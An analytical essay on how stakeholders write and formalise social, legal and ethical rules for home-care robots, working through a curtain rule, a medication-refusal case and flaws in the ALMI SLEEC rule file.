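The choice of proxy depends a good deal on who makes it. For autonomy, a lawyer might propose recorded consent, a carer might propose that users do up the buttons they can still manage, and a user might want to decide when to get up. Recorded consent needs little more than a microphone and storage, but the carer's proxy needs a robot that can judge how much help to give and wait while someone struggles with a cuff, which is much harder to build. If engineers choose alone, or have the last word, they will understandably prefer recorded consent because it is easier to implement.

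*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) raises a more basic objection to the four principles of bioethics. It argues that nobody can give a principle specific content, or weigh it against another, without some view of what is good and bad for people, and that the four principles do not include one. People also need such a view to choose between proxies. For example, choosing between recorded consent and doing up one's own buttons requires some idea of why it is good to be in charge of one's own dressing. Townsend and colleagues could reply that the stakeholders bring such ideas with them. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the choice of stakeholders more important, because the list of principles will not correct for a group that has no idea what it is like to be dressed by someone else.

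A team can test a proposed proxy by asking users and carers to describe cases where the robot satisfies the proxy but the user still feels wronged, and cases where it fails the proxy but the user would not have minded. The cases of the grey shirt and the unconscious person would probably come up quickly. The team should also record which principle each proxy stands for. Otherwise, an engineer may later see no reason not to replace the robot's spoken question with a box to tick at installation.

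## Finding exceptions to a rule and settling conflicts between values

A preliminary rule, such as opening the curtains whenever the user asks, usually serves one principle and may neglect others. In the three remaining stages of their process, Townsend and colleagues have stakeholders look for ways the rule could do harm, decide which principle should take priority, and write exceptions. Stakeholders then examine the revised rule in the same way, because an exception can cause new problems.

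### How stakeholders revise a rule

Stakeholders take one preliminary rule and ask how a robot that followed it could violate a norm. Each possible violation is a *concern*. In the dressing example, the concerns fall under privacy, autonomy, dignity, explainability and transparency, beneficence, and non-maleficence. Townsend and colleagues suggest using impact assessments, structured reviews of how a system might affect data protection, fairness or human rights. Lawyers also identify the applicable regulations and standards at this stage. When a rule raises a concern, stakeholders keep the rule but look for situations that need a different outcome.

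Some concerns are easy to resolve because the robot can satisfy everybody. For example, if it analyses the user's emotions, it can tell the user that it is doing so. Others involve a conflict, which Townsend and colleagues, following the philosopher John Horty, define as a situation where an agent ought to do two things but cannot do both. For instance, when an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it has reason to open them out of respect for the user's autonomy, but also reason to keep them closed to protect the user's privacy.

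To resolve a conflict, stakeholders decide which principle matters more in that situation. They then write a *defeater*, an "unless" clause that cancels the rule or replaces its response.

Finally, they label the rule as social, legal, ethical or cultural, and record its *impact*, meaning whether it helps or harms each principle. They grade the severity of each impact as high, moderate or low so that they can deal with serious harm first. Then they look for concerns again. When nobody raises a new one, they move on to the next preliminary rule.

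### The curtain rule in full

Townsend and colleagues apply this cycle to the curtain rule twice. The table shows the impact they record at each step, with a plus for help and a minus for harm, and adds the information the robot needs.

| Step | What the robot does | Recorded impact | What the robot must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rule | Opens the curtains when the user asks | None recorded | Whether the user has asked |
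| First exception | If the user is undressed, keeps them closed and explains why | − autonomy, − psychological health, + privacy, + explainability | Whether the user is undressed |
| Second exception | If the undressed user is highly distressed, opens them | + autonomy, + psychological health, − privacy | How distressed the user is |

The stakeholders first notice that opening the curtains could expose someone who is getting dressed. They judge privacy more important here than following the instruction, so they add the first exception. Explainability gets a plus because the robot also tells the user that it cannot open the curtains while they are undressed.

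When they review the new rule, they see that a refusal could itself badly upset the user. They grade this psychological harm as high severity and add the second exception, which allows some loss of privacy to prevent it. They label both exceptions ethical and social.

The impact labels do not all seem to cover the same part of a rule. The final minus for privacy applies only to the exception, an undressed and highly distressed user, since the rule still protects everyone else who is undressed. Another sample rule tells the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above, and is labelled a plus for both autonomy and privacy. Leaving curtains open does not improve anyone's privacy, so this label seems to describe the whole rule. A team should record the impact of each clause separately.

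These two curtain rules are also inconsistent. On the fifth floor, the robot may dress the user with the curtains open, but if the curtains are closed and the undressed user asks for daylight, it refuses to open them. Whoever wrote the first rule presumably thought that nobody could see in at that height, and the same reasoning should apply to the second.

Every exception also adds something the robot must know. An installer can enter the floor number once, but the robot would have to keep checking whether the user is undressed, and its inventory lists no capability for detecting this. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further exception for night-time, when the robot could open the curtains without exposing the user because the lights are off. To apply it, the robot would have to know whether the room was dark enough.

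Distress is harder because somebody must decide how much of it counts as "highly distressed". If the threshold is too high, the robot will refuse someone who is distraught, and if it is too low, the robot will expose someone who is only annoyed. An engineer who sets this threshold is weighing privacy against psychological harm, perhaps without realising it.

The second exception also has the odd effect that the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user who becomes upset enough, but still refuses one who calmly says, "I know I'm undressed, and I don't mind". Townsend and colleagues' rule for choosing clothes has the exception "unless the user advises otherwise". A similar clause in the curtain rule would support the user's autonomy better, and the robot could follow it using speech recognition, which it already has.

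### The duty that comes with detecting distress

The legal duty to tell users about emotion recognition, which was still a proposal when Townsend and colleagues wrote, is now part of the European Union's AI Act. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The notice must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first exposure. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

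The robot's distress detection, which may analyse speech and facial expressions, probably counts as emotion recognition. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as a recording of a face. *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives assessing stress as an example. A robot that reacted only when the user said "I'm very upset" might fall outside the definition, because it would rely on the meaning of the words.

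AKOS adds that the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and prohibits it in workplaces and education. A paid carer helping in a user's bedroom is at work there, so a team would need legal advice before letting the robot analyse the carer's face as well.

The duty to inform falls on the *deployer*, which the European Commission describes as a person or body using the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A care company that places the robot in someone's home would therefore have to inform the user. A person who bought the robot for their own use presumably would not count as a deployer, although their visitors might still want to know that it recognises emotions. The deployer does not have to explain what the system is for, so a notice that the robot recognises emotions could satisfy the law without telling the user that the robot may open the curtains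 when they look upset.

Townsend and colleagues turn the duty into a preliminary rule: when using emotion recognition to detect distress, inform the user. They label the rule legal and ethical, and record a plus for transparency, explainability and psychological health. The timing needs more work, because a robot that informs the user only when it detects distress is telling someone who is already upset that it has been analysing their face. If that is the first notice, it also comes too late to comply with the Act. The robot, or the care company, should inform the user before the system first runs.

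The Act protects everyone exposed to the system, including a visiting daughter. Either the robot must detect a new visitor and inform her, which requires another capability, or the care company must find a simpler way to inform her, such as a sign by the door. A user with a poor memory may also need reminding, even if one notice satisfies the law.

All this follows from the words "highly distressed" in the curtain rule. The recorded impact is also incomplete, because its minus for privacy covers only the open curtains. The robot would probably have to monitor the user's face and voice long before anyone mentioned curtains. Stakeholders who knew about this monitoring might prefer the clause that lets a calm user insist.

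### The theory behind the exceptions

The method draws on *defeasible reasoning*, in which people reach conclusions that further information can overturn. If stakeholders know only that the user has asked for the curtains to be opened, they conclude that the robot should open them. They withdraw this conclusion if they learn that the user is undressed, and return to it if they also learn that the user is highly distressed. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic* because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

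Here, the people writing the rules do this reasoning, and the robot receives the result, a finite list of conditions to check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* can therefore translate the finished rules into classical logic. It treats specialised logics as valuable for complex norms that nobody has yet turned into such rules.

Townsend and colleagues mention two ways of defeating a reason. A *rebutting* consideration is a contrary reason, such as privacy when a user asks the robot to open the curtains while undressed. The user's request still counts, so the robot owes them an explanation and might offer to open the curtains once they are dressed. An *undercutting* consideration breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. If the words "open the curtains" came from the television, the user has not asked for anything, and the robot can ignore the words.

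One rule forbids a home-care robot from calling for help without the user's assent. Silence might normally suggest refusal, but not when the user is unconscious. After a software check exposed this problem, Calinescu and colleagues limited the rule to users who are responsive. The robot therefore needs a new capability to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

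Philosophers disagree about what such exceptions imply about morality. Väyrynen and Knoks, whose work Townsend and colleagues also draw on, hold that moral principles have *hedges*, or built-in "unless" clauses. On this view, refusing to expose an undressed user does not break the principle behind following instructions, because that principle never applied unconditionally in such a case.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. The curtain rule has this pattern. *Particularists* conclude that moral principles do not determine whether an act is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), *generalists* think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and some think a principle can be made complete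 if it refers to all the relevant defeaters. Townsend and colleagues do not try to settle this dispute, but they consider the ideal of a completed principle flawed. They agree with Horty that nobody has produced a satisfactory rule that includes every qualification.

Another idea, *specification*, comes from the philosopher Henry Richardson. Specifying a norm means making it more definite for a particular kind of case, which can show that there is no conflict. If privacy means not being seen undressed through the window, opening the curtains in a dark room doesn't threaten it. In daylight the conflict remains, and stakeholders must still choose between the values.

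They choose by *salience*, the importance of a norm in a particular context. Townsend and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who suggests that people assess the gains and losses at stake instead of comparing whole values. With the curtains, they would compare a short wait for daylight with being seen undressed. The comparison changes if waiting would greatly distress the user. People can make a reasonable judgement here without a common scale for measuring privacy and distress.

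*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) instead uses a policy set in advance to prioritise some norms over others, then modifies or removes norms so that the remaining ones do not conflict. As with the exceptions in the curtain rule, the agent does not have to reason about norms while it is working. A policy should also resolve similar conflicts the same way, which would help with the two curtain rules. But a policy that always put privacy first would have kept the curtains closed even when the user was distressed.

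Salience describes the outcome of a judgement better than the way to reach one. A colleague told only that "privacy is more salient here" has little to argue with, but could check a record that the window faces a busy street and that the user can be dressed within ten minutes.

### A patient who refuses medicine

In a later article, *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) imagine a conflict with more at stake. A care robot's user refuses medication, which sets the user's autonomy against preventing harm.

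They map the decision on a *decision ladder*, a diagram that psychologists and engineers use to study decision-making. The left side of the ladder runs from the first alert up to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker predicts consequences and compares options with goals. The right side runs down through tasks and procedures to action. In this example, a timer alerts the robot that the medicine is due, and the robot informs the user and registers the refusal. Stakeholders decide in advance, at the top of the ladder, which goal should come first. The robot then carries out the matching procedure.

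The article gives the top of the ladder to people partly because machines could not yet do that kind of reasoning, though that may soon change. Its account of choice gives a better reason, which is that the stakeholders make the moral decision and the robot only carries it out.

The first ladder depends only on whether the medicine is critical to the user's health, as insulin is for someone with diabetes and a vitamin tablet usually is not. A second ladder adds exceptions based on how urgently the user needs the medicine and how often they have refused it, which produces four rules.

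| Situation | What the robot should do | Principle that prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Critical medicine, high urgency | Administer it and call support immediately | Preventing harm |
| Critical medicine, moderate or low urgency | Wait two hours, then administer it and call support | Preventing harm, after a delay |
| Non-critical medicine | Leave it and count the refusal | Autonomy |
| Non-critical medicine, ten refusals in a row | Call support and reset the count | Autonomy, with a check by people |

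The ladder helps stakeholders replace the choice between autonomy and safety with questions about the medicine that a nurse can answer. As with the curtains, each answer becomes a measure. The robot needs measures of whether the medicine is critical, how urgent it is, and how many times the user has refused it.

These facts also interact, which a list of pluses and minuses would hide. In the four rules, urgency matters only if the medicine is critical. Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that one often cannot determine an act's moral status by adding up each factor's separate contribution. Stakeholders should therefore discuss combinations of facts, because asking how much urgency matters in general would produce a misleading answer.

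The rules do not consider whether the user understands what refusing means, which many doctors would want to know. In many legal systems, an adult who is capable of making the decision may refuse even life-saving treatment. The first rule nevertheless requires the robot to administer a critical medicine after a refusal, and the article does not explain what "administer" would involve if the user would not open their mouth. It does acknowledge that real cases might require an assessment of the user's emotional or cognitive state. Until the rules include that measure, it would be safer for the robot to call support and leave the medicine to a person.

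Some decisions also change when the article restates the rules in SLEEC, a structured notation for such rules. The two-hour delay covers moderate and low urgency in the plain-language rule but only low urgency in the formal version, so the robot would administer a moderately urgent medicine within one minute. For non-critical medicine, the formal rule requires the robot to count the refusal but omits the instruction not to administer the medicine, which protected autonomy. Stakeholders who had approved only the plain-language rules would not have agreed to either change.

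The article proposes that stakeholders make fairer choices by using John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. It cites experiments in which people who reasoned this way were more likely to favour whoever was worst off. The technique could lead a nurse to imagine being the patient, but it doesn't settle whether someone who falls ill after refusing medicine is worse off than someone whom a machine treats against their will.

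The article also leaves open whether the system should rank its rules. The four rules, like the curtain rule, are illustrations. Townsend and colleagues had not yet gathered stakeholders' views for their ladders, and they propose semi-structured interviews as the next step. One passage names patients among the people to consult, but another describes the stakeholders as doctors, nurses and carers. Leaving patients out of a decision about when to override them would be a serious mistake.

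### When stakeholders still disagree

A carer may think that distress justifies opening the curtains on an undressed person, while the person's daughter finds this unacceptable. Townsend and colleagues value participation chiefly for the legitimacy it gives the rules, and do not assume that more discussion will end such disagreements. They also doubt that letting a machine decide would help, because people would then argue about whether it had any right to.

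Discussion can still narrow a dispute. The carer and the daughter probably agree that the robot should normally keep the curtains closed and that it should try to calm the user. They can then focus on what should happen if the robot fails to calm the user. Townsend and colleagues say that stakeholders should record any disagreement they cannot resolve and adopt a policy for how to proceed.

In *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles*, Rakow (2025) and her group similarly want developers of self-driving cars to make value conflicts visible during design, so that they can see where the vehicle needs a decision about values and where its autonomy should end. Developers can do this before anyone has resolved the conflicts.

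A robot must do something when the user asks it to open the curtains, even if the group has not agreed on the rule. If the group leaves out the second exception because it cannot agree, the robot will keep refusing, as the daughter wants. If the group had failed to agree on the first exception, the robot would open the curtains for everyone. An unresolved disagreement therefore favours whichever version of the rule is already in place. A group should choose its fallback deliberately. For the curtains, it could ask each user, when they are calm, what they would want.

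Calinescu and colleagues propose a process in which a lasting disagreement over the requirements is one reason to cancel the project. Cancelling seems excessive for a dispute about curtains, which the team could avoid by removing the robot's control over them. It is easier to defend for a robot that may medicate people who have refused medication.

### When to stop adding exceptions

Stakeholders can always think of another possible exception. The user might be undressed but behind a screen, or the person outside might be a window cleaner. Townsend and colleagues describe the search for exceptions as *indefinite*. They do not expect a group to find every exception, and the group has to stop somewhere because people must be able to learn and use the rules.

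One suggestion is to stop when it is reasonably obvious that refining the rule would add nothing relevant. Another is to stop when developing the argument further would not make anyone more confident in it. This second test comes from work on *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable. Both tests depend on who takes part. Four engineers may run out of doubts about the curtain rule in ten minutes because none of them has ever needed help to dress.

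Townsend and colleagues compare the decision to stop with a clause proposed by the philosopher Richard Holton. Holton adds the premise "That's it!" to a moral argument to state that no further relevant considerations would change the conclusion. Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that this premise involves a vicious circle. The circle might arise because a person may already need to know the right conclusion to know that nothing else is relevant. A group writing rules can use the clause to mark where they decided to stop, but not to show that they were right to stop there.

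In 2026, Calinescu and colleagues still described the problem as open. They quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances, and say it is hard to tell when a rule set and its defeaters are sufficient. They call for formal stopping criteria and for methods to help stakeholders negotiate which values should come first.

Until such criteria exist, a team could show each rule to users and carers who did not help write it, and keep looking for exceptions as long as they raise serious new cases. It should search longer where a missed exception could injure someone. Before adding an exception, the team should check whether the robot can reliably detect when it applies, because an exception that the robot often misapplies may do more harm than the rare case it was meant to cover.

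## Stating the events, measures and deadlines a rule needs

Once stakeholders have agreed on a rule in ordinary words, the team rewrites it in the SLEEC language, the structured notation that Getir Yaman and colleagues introduced in 2023. A specification in this language is a file with two parts. The first declares the events, measures and constants (fixed values, such as a limit). The second contains the rules that use them. A rule has this form:

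```
when EVENT and CONDITION then RESPONSE within TIME
unless CONDITION then RESPONSE
```

Only the event and the first response are compulsory. The mealtime rule for the ALMI home-care robot uses most of the other slots:

```
when MonitorMealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

By convention, event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. The response is an event that must happen or, after the word "not", one that must not happen. In the language's 2025 definition, each response names a single event, so "keep the curtains closed and explain why" takes more than one rule. The ALMI file solves a similar problem with an event called FireSafetyMeasures, which triggers three further rules that make the robot open the windows, ask whether the user is all right and inform a caregiver.

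A rule can also include a fallback after the word "otherwise". Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm within two seconds. If it misses that deadline, its loudspeaker may be broken, so it must fly home. An "unless" clause, by contrast, applies when the situation calls for a different response.

The stakeholders who helped to design the language strongly preferred "unless" to the "if-then-else" of programming languages, and found that it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. Exceptions are less convenient for software because, as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) points out, they let people write the same rule in many equivalent ways. Feng and colleagues therefore convert each rule to a standard form without exceptions before checking it. "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request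 unless the user is underdressed" becomes "when there is a request and the user is not underdressed, open the curtains within 30 minutes". Both versions require the same behaviour, but the second no longer shows that obeying the user is the default, so stakeholders should keep the first for their own discussions.

### Questions that fill the slots

Researchers have described several exercises in which stakeholders wrote rules, but without giving the wording of any questions. In 2023 Getir Yaman and colleagues asked eight people to define requirements for systems in their own projects. Feng and colleagues formed teams of one or two technical stakeholders and one to four non-technical ones. Each team wrote its rules, then met to review and agree on them. Kolyakov and colleagues report only that participants had to write requirements from a description of the system's capabilities.

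The questions in the following table are therefore a reconstruction from the language's grammar, with one question for each slot.

| Slot | Question for stakeholders |
|---|---|
| Event after "when" | What happens that the system must notice? |
| Condition after "and" | What else must the system know at that moment? |
| Response after "then" | What must it do, or not do? |
| Time after "within" | By when must it act, or for how long must it hold back? |
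| Response after "otherwise" | What should it do if it misses the deadline? |
| Condition after "unless" | What would change the answer, and how would the system know? |
| Response after the exception | What should it do instead, and may it still do the original thing? |

A carer or a lawyer can answer most of these questions without learning the notation. An engineer needs to be present for the questions about noticing and knowing, because each answer to those becomes an event or measure that somebody has to build.

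### Types of measure

The 15 measures in the ALMI specification, published in the Normative Requirements Repository, cover the language's three types.

| Type | Values | Measures in the ALMI file |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | True or false | Twelve, including userOccupied, humanAssents and hazardDetected |
| Numeric | A number | One, timeBetweenMeals |
| Scale | Words in a fixed order | Two, riskLevel (low, medium, high) and needLevel (nlow, nmedium, nhigh) |

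The choice of type affects who sets the threshold. If distress is boolean, the engineer who builds the detector sets it, and the rule doesn't show that a threshold was chosen. A scale lets stakeholders choose the level at which an exception applies, but somebody must still describe each level. For example, one exception in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) applies when the emergency level is above "L4", which a nurse couldn't interpret without a description of the levels.

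The ALMI file uses the same measure, riskLevel, in rules about cooking, about a user who changes their mind and about a user who moves a household item. One reading must therefore cover risks as different as burns and misplaced items. Stakeholders might set a different threshold for each kind of risk if the file had separate measures.

People need to agree on the unit of a numeric measure. The file compares the time between meals with a constant of 28,800 but gives no unit. If the number is in seconds, the limit is eight hours. Someone who eats dinner at 7 pm and breakfast at 8 am would exceed it every night, and a rule tells the robot to inform a caregiver when that happens. Getir Yaman and colleagues allow a team to leave a constant without a value until deployment, when it can reflect the user's preferences, which would suit mealtimes well.

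None of the three types records how certain or how recent a reading is. In 2023 Getir Yaman and colleagues planned to add probabilities to the language. Calinescu and colleagues ask how often a system should refresh each measure, since a person's consent may last for days or weeks while the system makes decisions many times a second. Until the language can express these details, the team could write them in a comment beside the measure's declaration, for example "ask again every morning".

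### The formal meaning of a rule

Software can check a rule only if there is an exact definition of which behaviour obeys it. The York and Toronto groups define this differently.

In York's 2025 definition, each rule becomes a process in *tock-CSP*, a mathematical notation for systems that interact over time. An event called "tock" marks one unit of time, which is one second in York's tool. The process waits for the rule's trigger event and then immediately reads the measures in the condition. If the condition is true, the process monitors the response before waiting for the next trigger; otherwise, it goes straight back to waiting. For the mealtime rule, the process allows up to 600 tocks before the robot informs the user.

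Feng and colleagues at Toronto and York describe the system's behaviour as a *trace*, a sequence of time points that each record the time, the events that occur and the value of every measure. If the trigger occurs at time *d* and the response has a time limit of *t*, the robot obeys the rule when the response occurs at some point from *d* to *d + t*. It obeys a prohibition when the forbidden event does not occur in that interval. For example, a robot that must announce a noon meal within ten minutes obeys the rule if it first announces the meal at 12:08, but breaks it if it first does so at 12:11.

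In both definitions, the robot reads the measures when the trigger occurs. Stakeholders could easily miss this, because in ordinary speech "unless the user objects" also covers an objection made a minute later.

### A person on the floor

Rule R3 in the ALMI file covers a fall:

```
when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencyServices
unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencyServices
```

The next table applies the questions to R3 and adds some decisions that the rule leaves open.

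| Question | Answer in the file | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What must the robot notice? | A person on the floor | Does someone looking for a dropped spoon count? |
| What else must it know? | Nothing | Does the rule cover visitors? |
| What must it do? | Call the emergency services | Should it try a relative first? |
| By when? | No answer | How long may it spend finding out what is wrong? |
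| What if it misses the deadline? | No answer | Whom should it contact if the call fails? |
| What changes the answer? | The person does not assent | How should it ask, and how long should it wait? |
| What should it do instead? | Not call | For how long, and what if the person gets worse? |

In their 2026 version of R3, Calinescu and colleagues give the robot four minutes to call. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call for four minutes. After a check, they shorten this second period to one minute. Once it ends, the robot may call, but the rule does not require it to call or to ask again.

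The outcome then depends on how often HumanOnFloor occurs. If it occurs once for each fall, the robot does not decide again whether to call when a person who refused help loses consciousness ten minutes later. If it occurs every 30 seconds while the person lies there, each occurrence without assent starts a new ban on calling, at least under Feng and colleagues' definition, so the robot may never be free to call. Stakeholders are unlikely to think of this unless an engineer explains how the detector reports a fall.

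A more basic problem is that the robot reads humanAssents when it detects the person, before it has asked them anything. A boolean measure has no value for "not asked yet". If the engineers set it to false until the person agrees, the exception applies immediately and forbids the call. A correction in the Repository adds an event for asking the person, but the corrected rule reads the answer when the robot asks, which is still too early.

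The team could avoid this by having the robot decide only after it has asked and waited for, say, 30 seconds. The measure could be a scale of "refused", "unanswered" and "agreed", and the robot would call unless the person had refused. This version would also cover an unconscious person, without the separate measure of responsiveness that Calinescu and colleagues add.

### Moments and lasting states

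The same problem affects other ALMI rules. One requires the robot to "interfere safely" when it allows the user to cook and there is a hazard or a high level of risk. The robot checks for a hazard only at the moment it allows the cooking, so the rule does not apply if a pan catches fire ten minutes later.

Another rule requires the robot to call the emergency services within five minutes of a smoke alarm, unless the user disables the alarm and it does not restart. The exception seems to be meant for burnt toast. But the robot checks both conditions when the alarm sounds, and the user can hardly have disabled it by then. Taken literally, the rule would make the robot call the emergency services nearly every time burnt toast sets off the alarm.

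The privacy rule about the robot's data history has the same fault. It triggers when the robot is deployed, so it does not cover an unauthorised visitor who asks to see the data a week later. The rule would work better if it triggered when someone asked for the data, and the robot then checked whether that person was authorised.

A sensible engineer might notice what the stakeholders meant and build that instead. The robot would then follow different rules from the ones the checking software had analysed, and nobody would know whether the intended rules conflicted.

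Stakeholders can find these faults by asking of each condition, "If this becomes true later, should the robot react?" If so, the file needs an event for the change, such as a hazard appearing, because a measure cannot trigger a rule by itself.

### When a rule has no deadline

In the uncorrected ALMI file, only two of the 33 rules, the mealtime reminder and the call after a smoke alarm, state a time. The meaning of a missing time depends on whose definition the software uses.

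In York's definition, a required response without a deadline may come at any later time. In Feng and colleagues' definition, a missing limit is a limit of zero, so the response must come at the same instant as the trigger. Suppose someone falls and agrees to a call under R3. The robot could call two days later and still obey the rule in York's definition, but it would break the rule in Feng and colleagues' definition by calling after ten seconds, and presumably no stakeholder wanted either result.

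York's 2025 definition requires a time limit for each prohibition, so that a rule cannot disable an event permanently. The ALMI file contains three prohibitions without time limits, and under Feng and colleagues' definition, each lasts for only an instant. One forbids the robot from giving the user dangerous objects when the user becomes unpredictable, but under this definition the robot could hand over a knife a second later.

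The stakeholders probably meant the ban to last while the user remained unpredictable. The language has no word for "while" or "until" in a rule, but the team can get much the same effect by swapping the event and the measure. The rule would start each time the user asks for a dangerous object, and the robot would then check whether the user was unpredictable.

None of the ALMI rules uses "otherwise", so the file does not define what the robot should do when a required call fails. This hardly matters for a lunch reminder, but for an emergency call the team should probably add a time limit and a second person to contact.

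### What "unless" commits the robot to

The translation into classical logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* depends on the meaning of "unless". Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in taking "P unless Q" to mean only "if not Q, then P".

Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A listener will probably conclude that Ana does not attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may attend remotely from there. The conclusion is therefore something the sentence suggests, rather than part of its meaning.

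On this reading, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" still allows the robot to open them when the user is undressed. In the York language too, an exception without its own response only removes the requirement. For example, one rule requires the dressing robot to start dressing the user within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. If they are open, the robot may wait, but it may also start dressing the user in view of the street.

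An ALMI rule requires the robot to have an appropriate appearance unless the user needs special accommodations, in which case the rule requires nothing. The people who wrote it presumably wanted the robot to look different for these users, perhaps less frightening.

Troquard and colleagues use "unless Q, in which case R" to say what happens when an exception Q to a rule P holds. This combines "if not Q, then P" and "if Q, then R". Stakeholders can likewise say what happens under every exception, even if it is only "the robot may do either".

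*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to treating "unless" as a simple "or", which is logically equivalent to Quine's reading. With two exceptions, a rule such as "open the curtains unless the user is undressed, unless the user is distressed" becomes ambiguous. It could mean "open, or undressed, or distressed", which releases the robot from the request if either exception is true, or "open or undressed, and open or distressed", which releases it only if both are true. Giving each exception its own "in which case" and stating how the exceptions are nested avoids this ambiguity.

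### Truth tables for two exceptions

The full curtain rule has two exceptions, the first for a user who is undressed and the second for a user who is highly distressed.

Troquard and colleagues give a letter to each fact the robot senses and to each obligation. The user asks (*a*), is dressed (*d*) or is highly distressed (*h*). The robot ought to open the curtains (*o*), ought not to open them (*n*) or ought to say why it can't (*s*). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes:

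(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Standard reasoning software can use this formula and the facts to work out what the robot ought to do. However, *o* and *n* are separate letters, so the formula allows the robot to be obliged both to open the curtains and to keep them closed. An engineer would have to add that the robot can't do both before the software could report a conflict.

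In the logical reading, the second exception matters only if the first one holds. In York's definition, the last exception whose condition is true decides the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold. The following table gives the result for each combination when the user has asked for the curtains to be opened.

| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot must do | Decided in York's definition by | Decided in the logical reading by |
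|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open the curtains | Basic rule | Basic rule |
| No | Yes | Open the curtains | Second exception | Basic rule |
| Yes | No | Keep them closed and explain | First exception | First exception |
| Yes | Yes | Open the curtains | Second exception | Second exception |

The two definitions agree in all four rows, but only because the second exception and the basic rule require the same action. They differ on a rule for the firefighting drone from Getir Yaman and colleagues:

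```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | York's definition | Logical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the last exception by saying that such heat suggests a nearby fire, which matters more than the objection to filming a bystander. This reason applies only when there is a bystander, so it does not explain why York's definition also allows the drone to stay silent when nobody is near.

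English allows both readings of "unless", and each group can express the other's. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could group the exceptions differently, and the York language has curly brackets to show what an exception applies to. But the person who writes the rule has to know that there is a choice. For a care robot, the difference would matter if the second exception in the curtain rule were "call the support team". If a dressed but distressed user asked for daylight, the robot would call the support team under York's definition and open the curtains under the logical reading.

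Stakeholders can settle this without the formula by filling in the table before anyone writes the rule. An engineer can then compare their answers with the results of the formal version. Two yes-or-no conditions produce four rows, which a group can discuss in a few minutes. Five conditions produce 32 rows, so it might be better to split the rule.

### Names that hide a judgement

Two of the measures declared in the ALMI file, kitchenSafe and alarmOn, do not appear in any rule, concern or purpose. They may be unnecessary, in which case an engineer working from the declarations might spend weeks building a kitchen safety detector that the robot never uses. Or the stakeholders may have intended a rule about kitchen safety and forgotten to write it. Readers can't tell which from the file, but a list of where each measure is used would at least have prompted someone to ask.

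The file also contains the opposite mistake. A rule uses an event called RemindUserOfLimitation, but the declared event is RemindUserOfLimitations. Kolyakov and colleagues found that stakeholders often forgot to define events, chose the wrong data type or misspelt a name, and then had to guess what was wrong because the tool gave them no help. The newer version of the tool completes names as people type and checks the file for these errors.

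Checking software cannot detect when an event name is spelt correctly but leaves undefined what the robot must do. One rule for the ALMI robot requires the event ConsiderUserPractices when the robot gives a suggestion. This is the file's main provision for cultural sensitivity, but it does not specify which practices count or what the robot should do about them. The software would give the same results if someone renamed the event E27. A programmer could satisfy the rule by having the robot write "user practices considered" in a log.

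The rule also allows the robot to suggest a pork dish to a Muslim user and consider the user's practices afterwards, because the suggestion is the trigger and a response cannot come before its trigger. Starting the rule when the robot is preparing a suggestion would at least put the check before the suggestion.

The event AgentHasAppropriateAppearance is used in a rule that applies while people are preparing the robot for deployment, and the robot presumably can't change its own casing. The decision about its appearance is for the team and the user to make, and they could look at the robot together. Writing the decision as an event makes it seem that the robot will make it.

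RemindLater has a similar gap, although it looks much more concrete. No rule starts from this event, so nothing requires the robot to come back after it postpones a reminder. A user with a poor memory who was on the telephone at noon could miss lunch even though the robot had obeyed the mealtime rule.

The file's 11 formal concerns do little to expose these gaps, because nine of them each describe the violation of one existing rule. One, for example, is that the robot gives a suggestion without considering the user's practices. A check for this concern can't find a problem while the matching rule is in the file, and it relies on the same undefined name. Concerns would be more useful if someone who had not written the rules described them as incidents, such as "the robot suggested food that the user's religion forbids".

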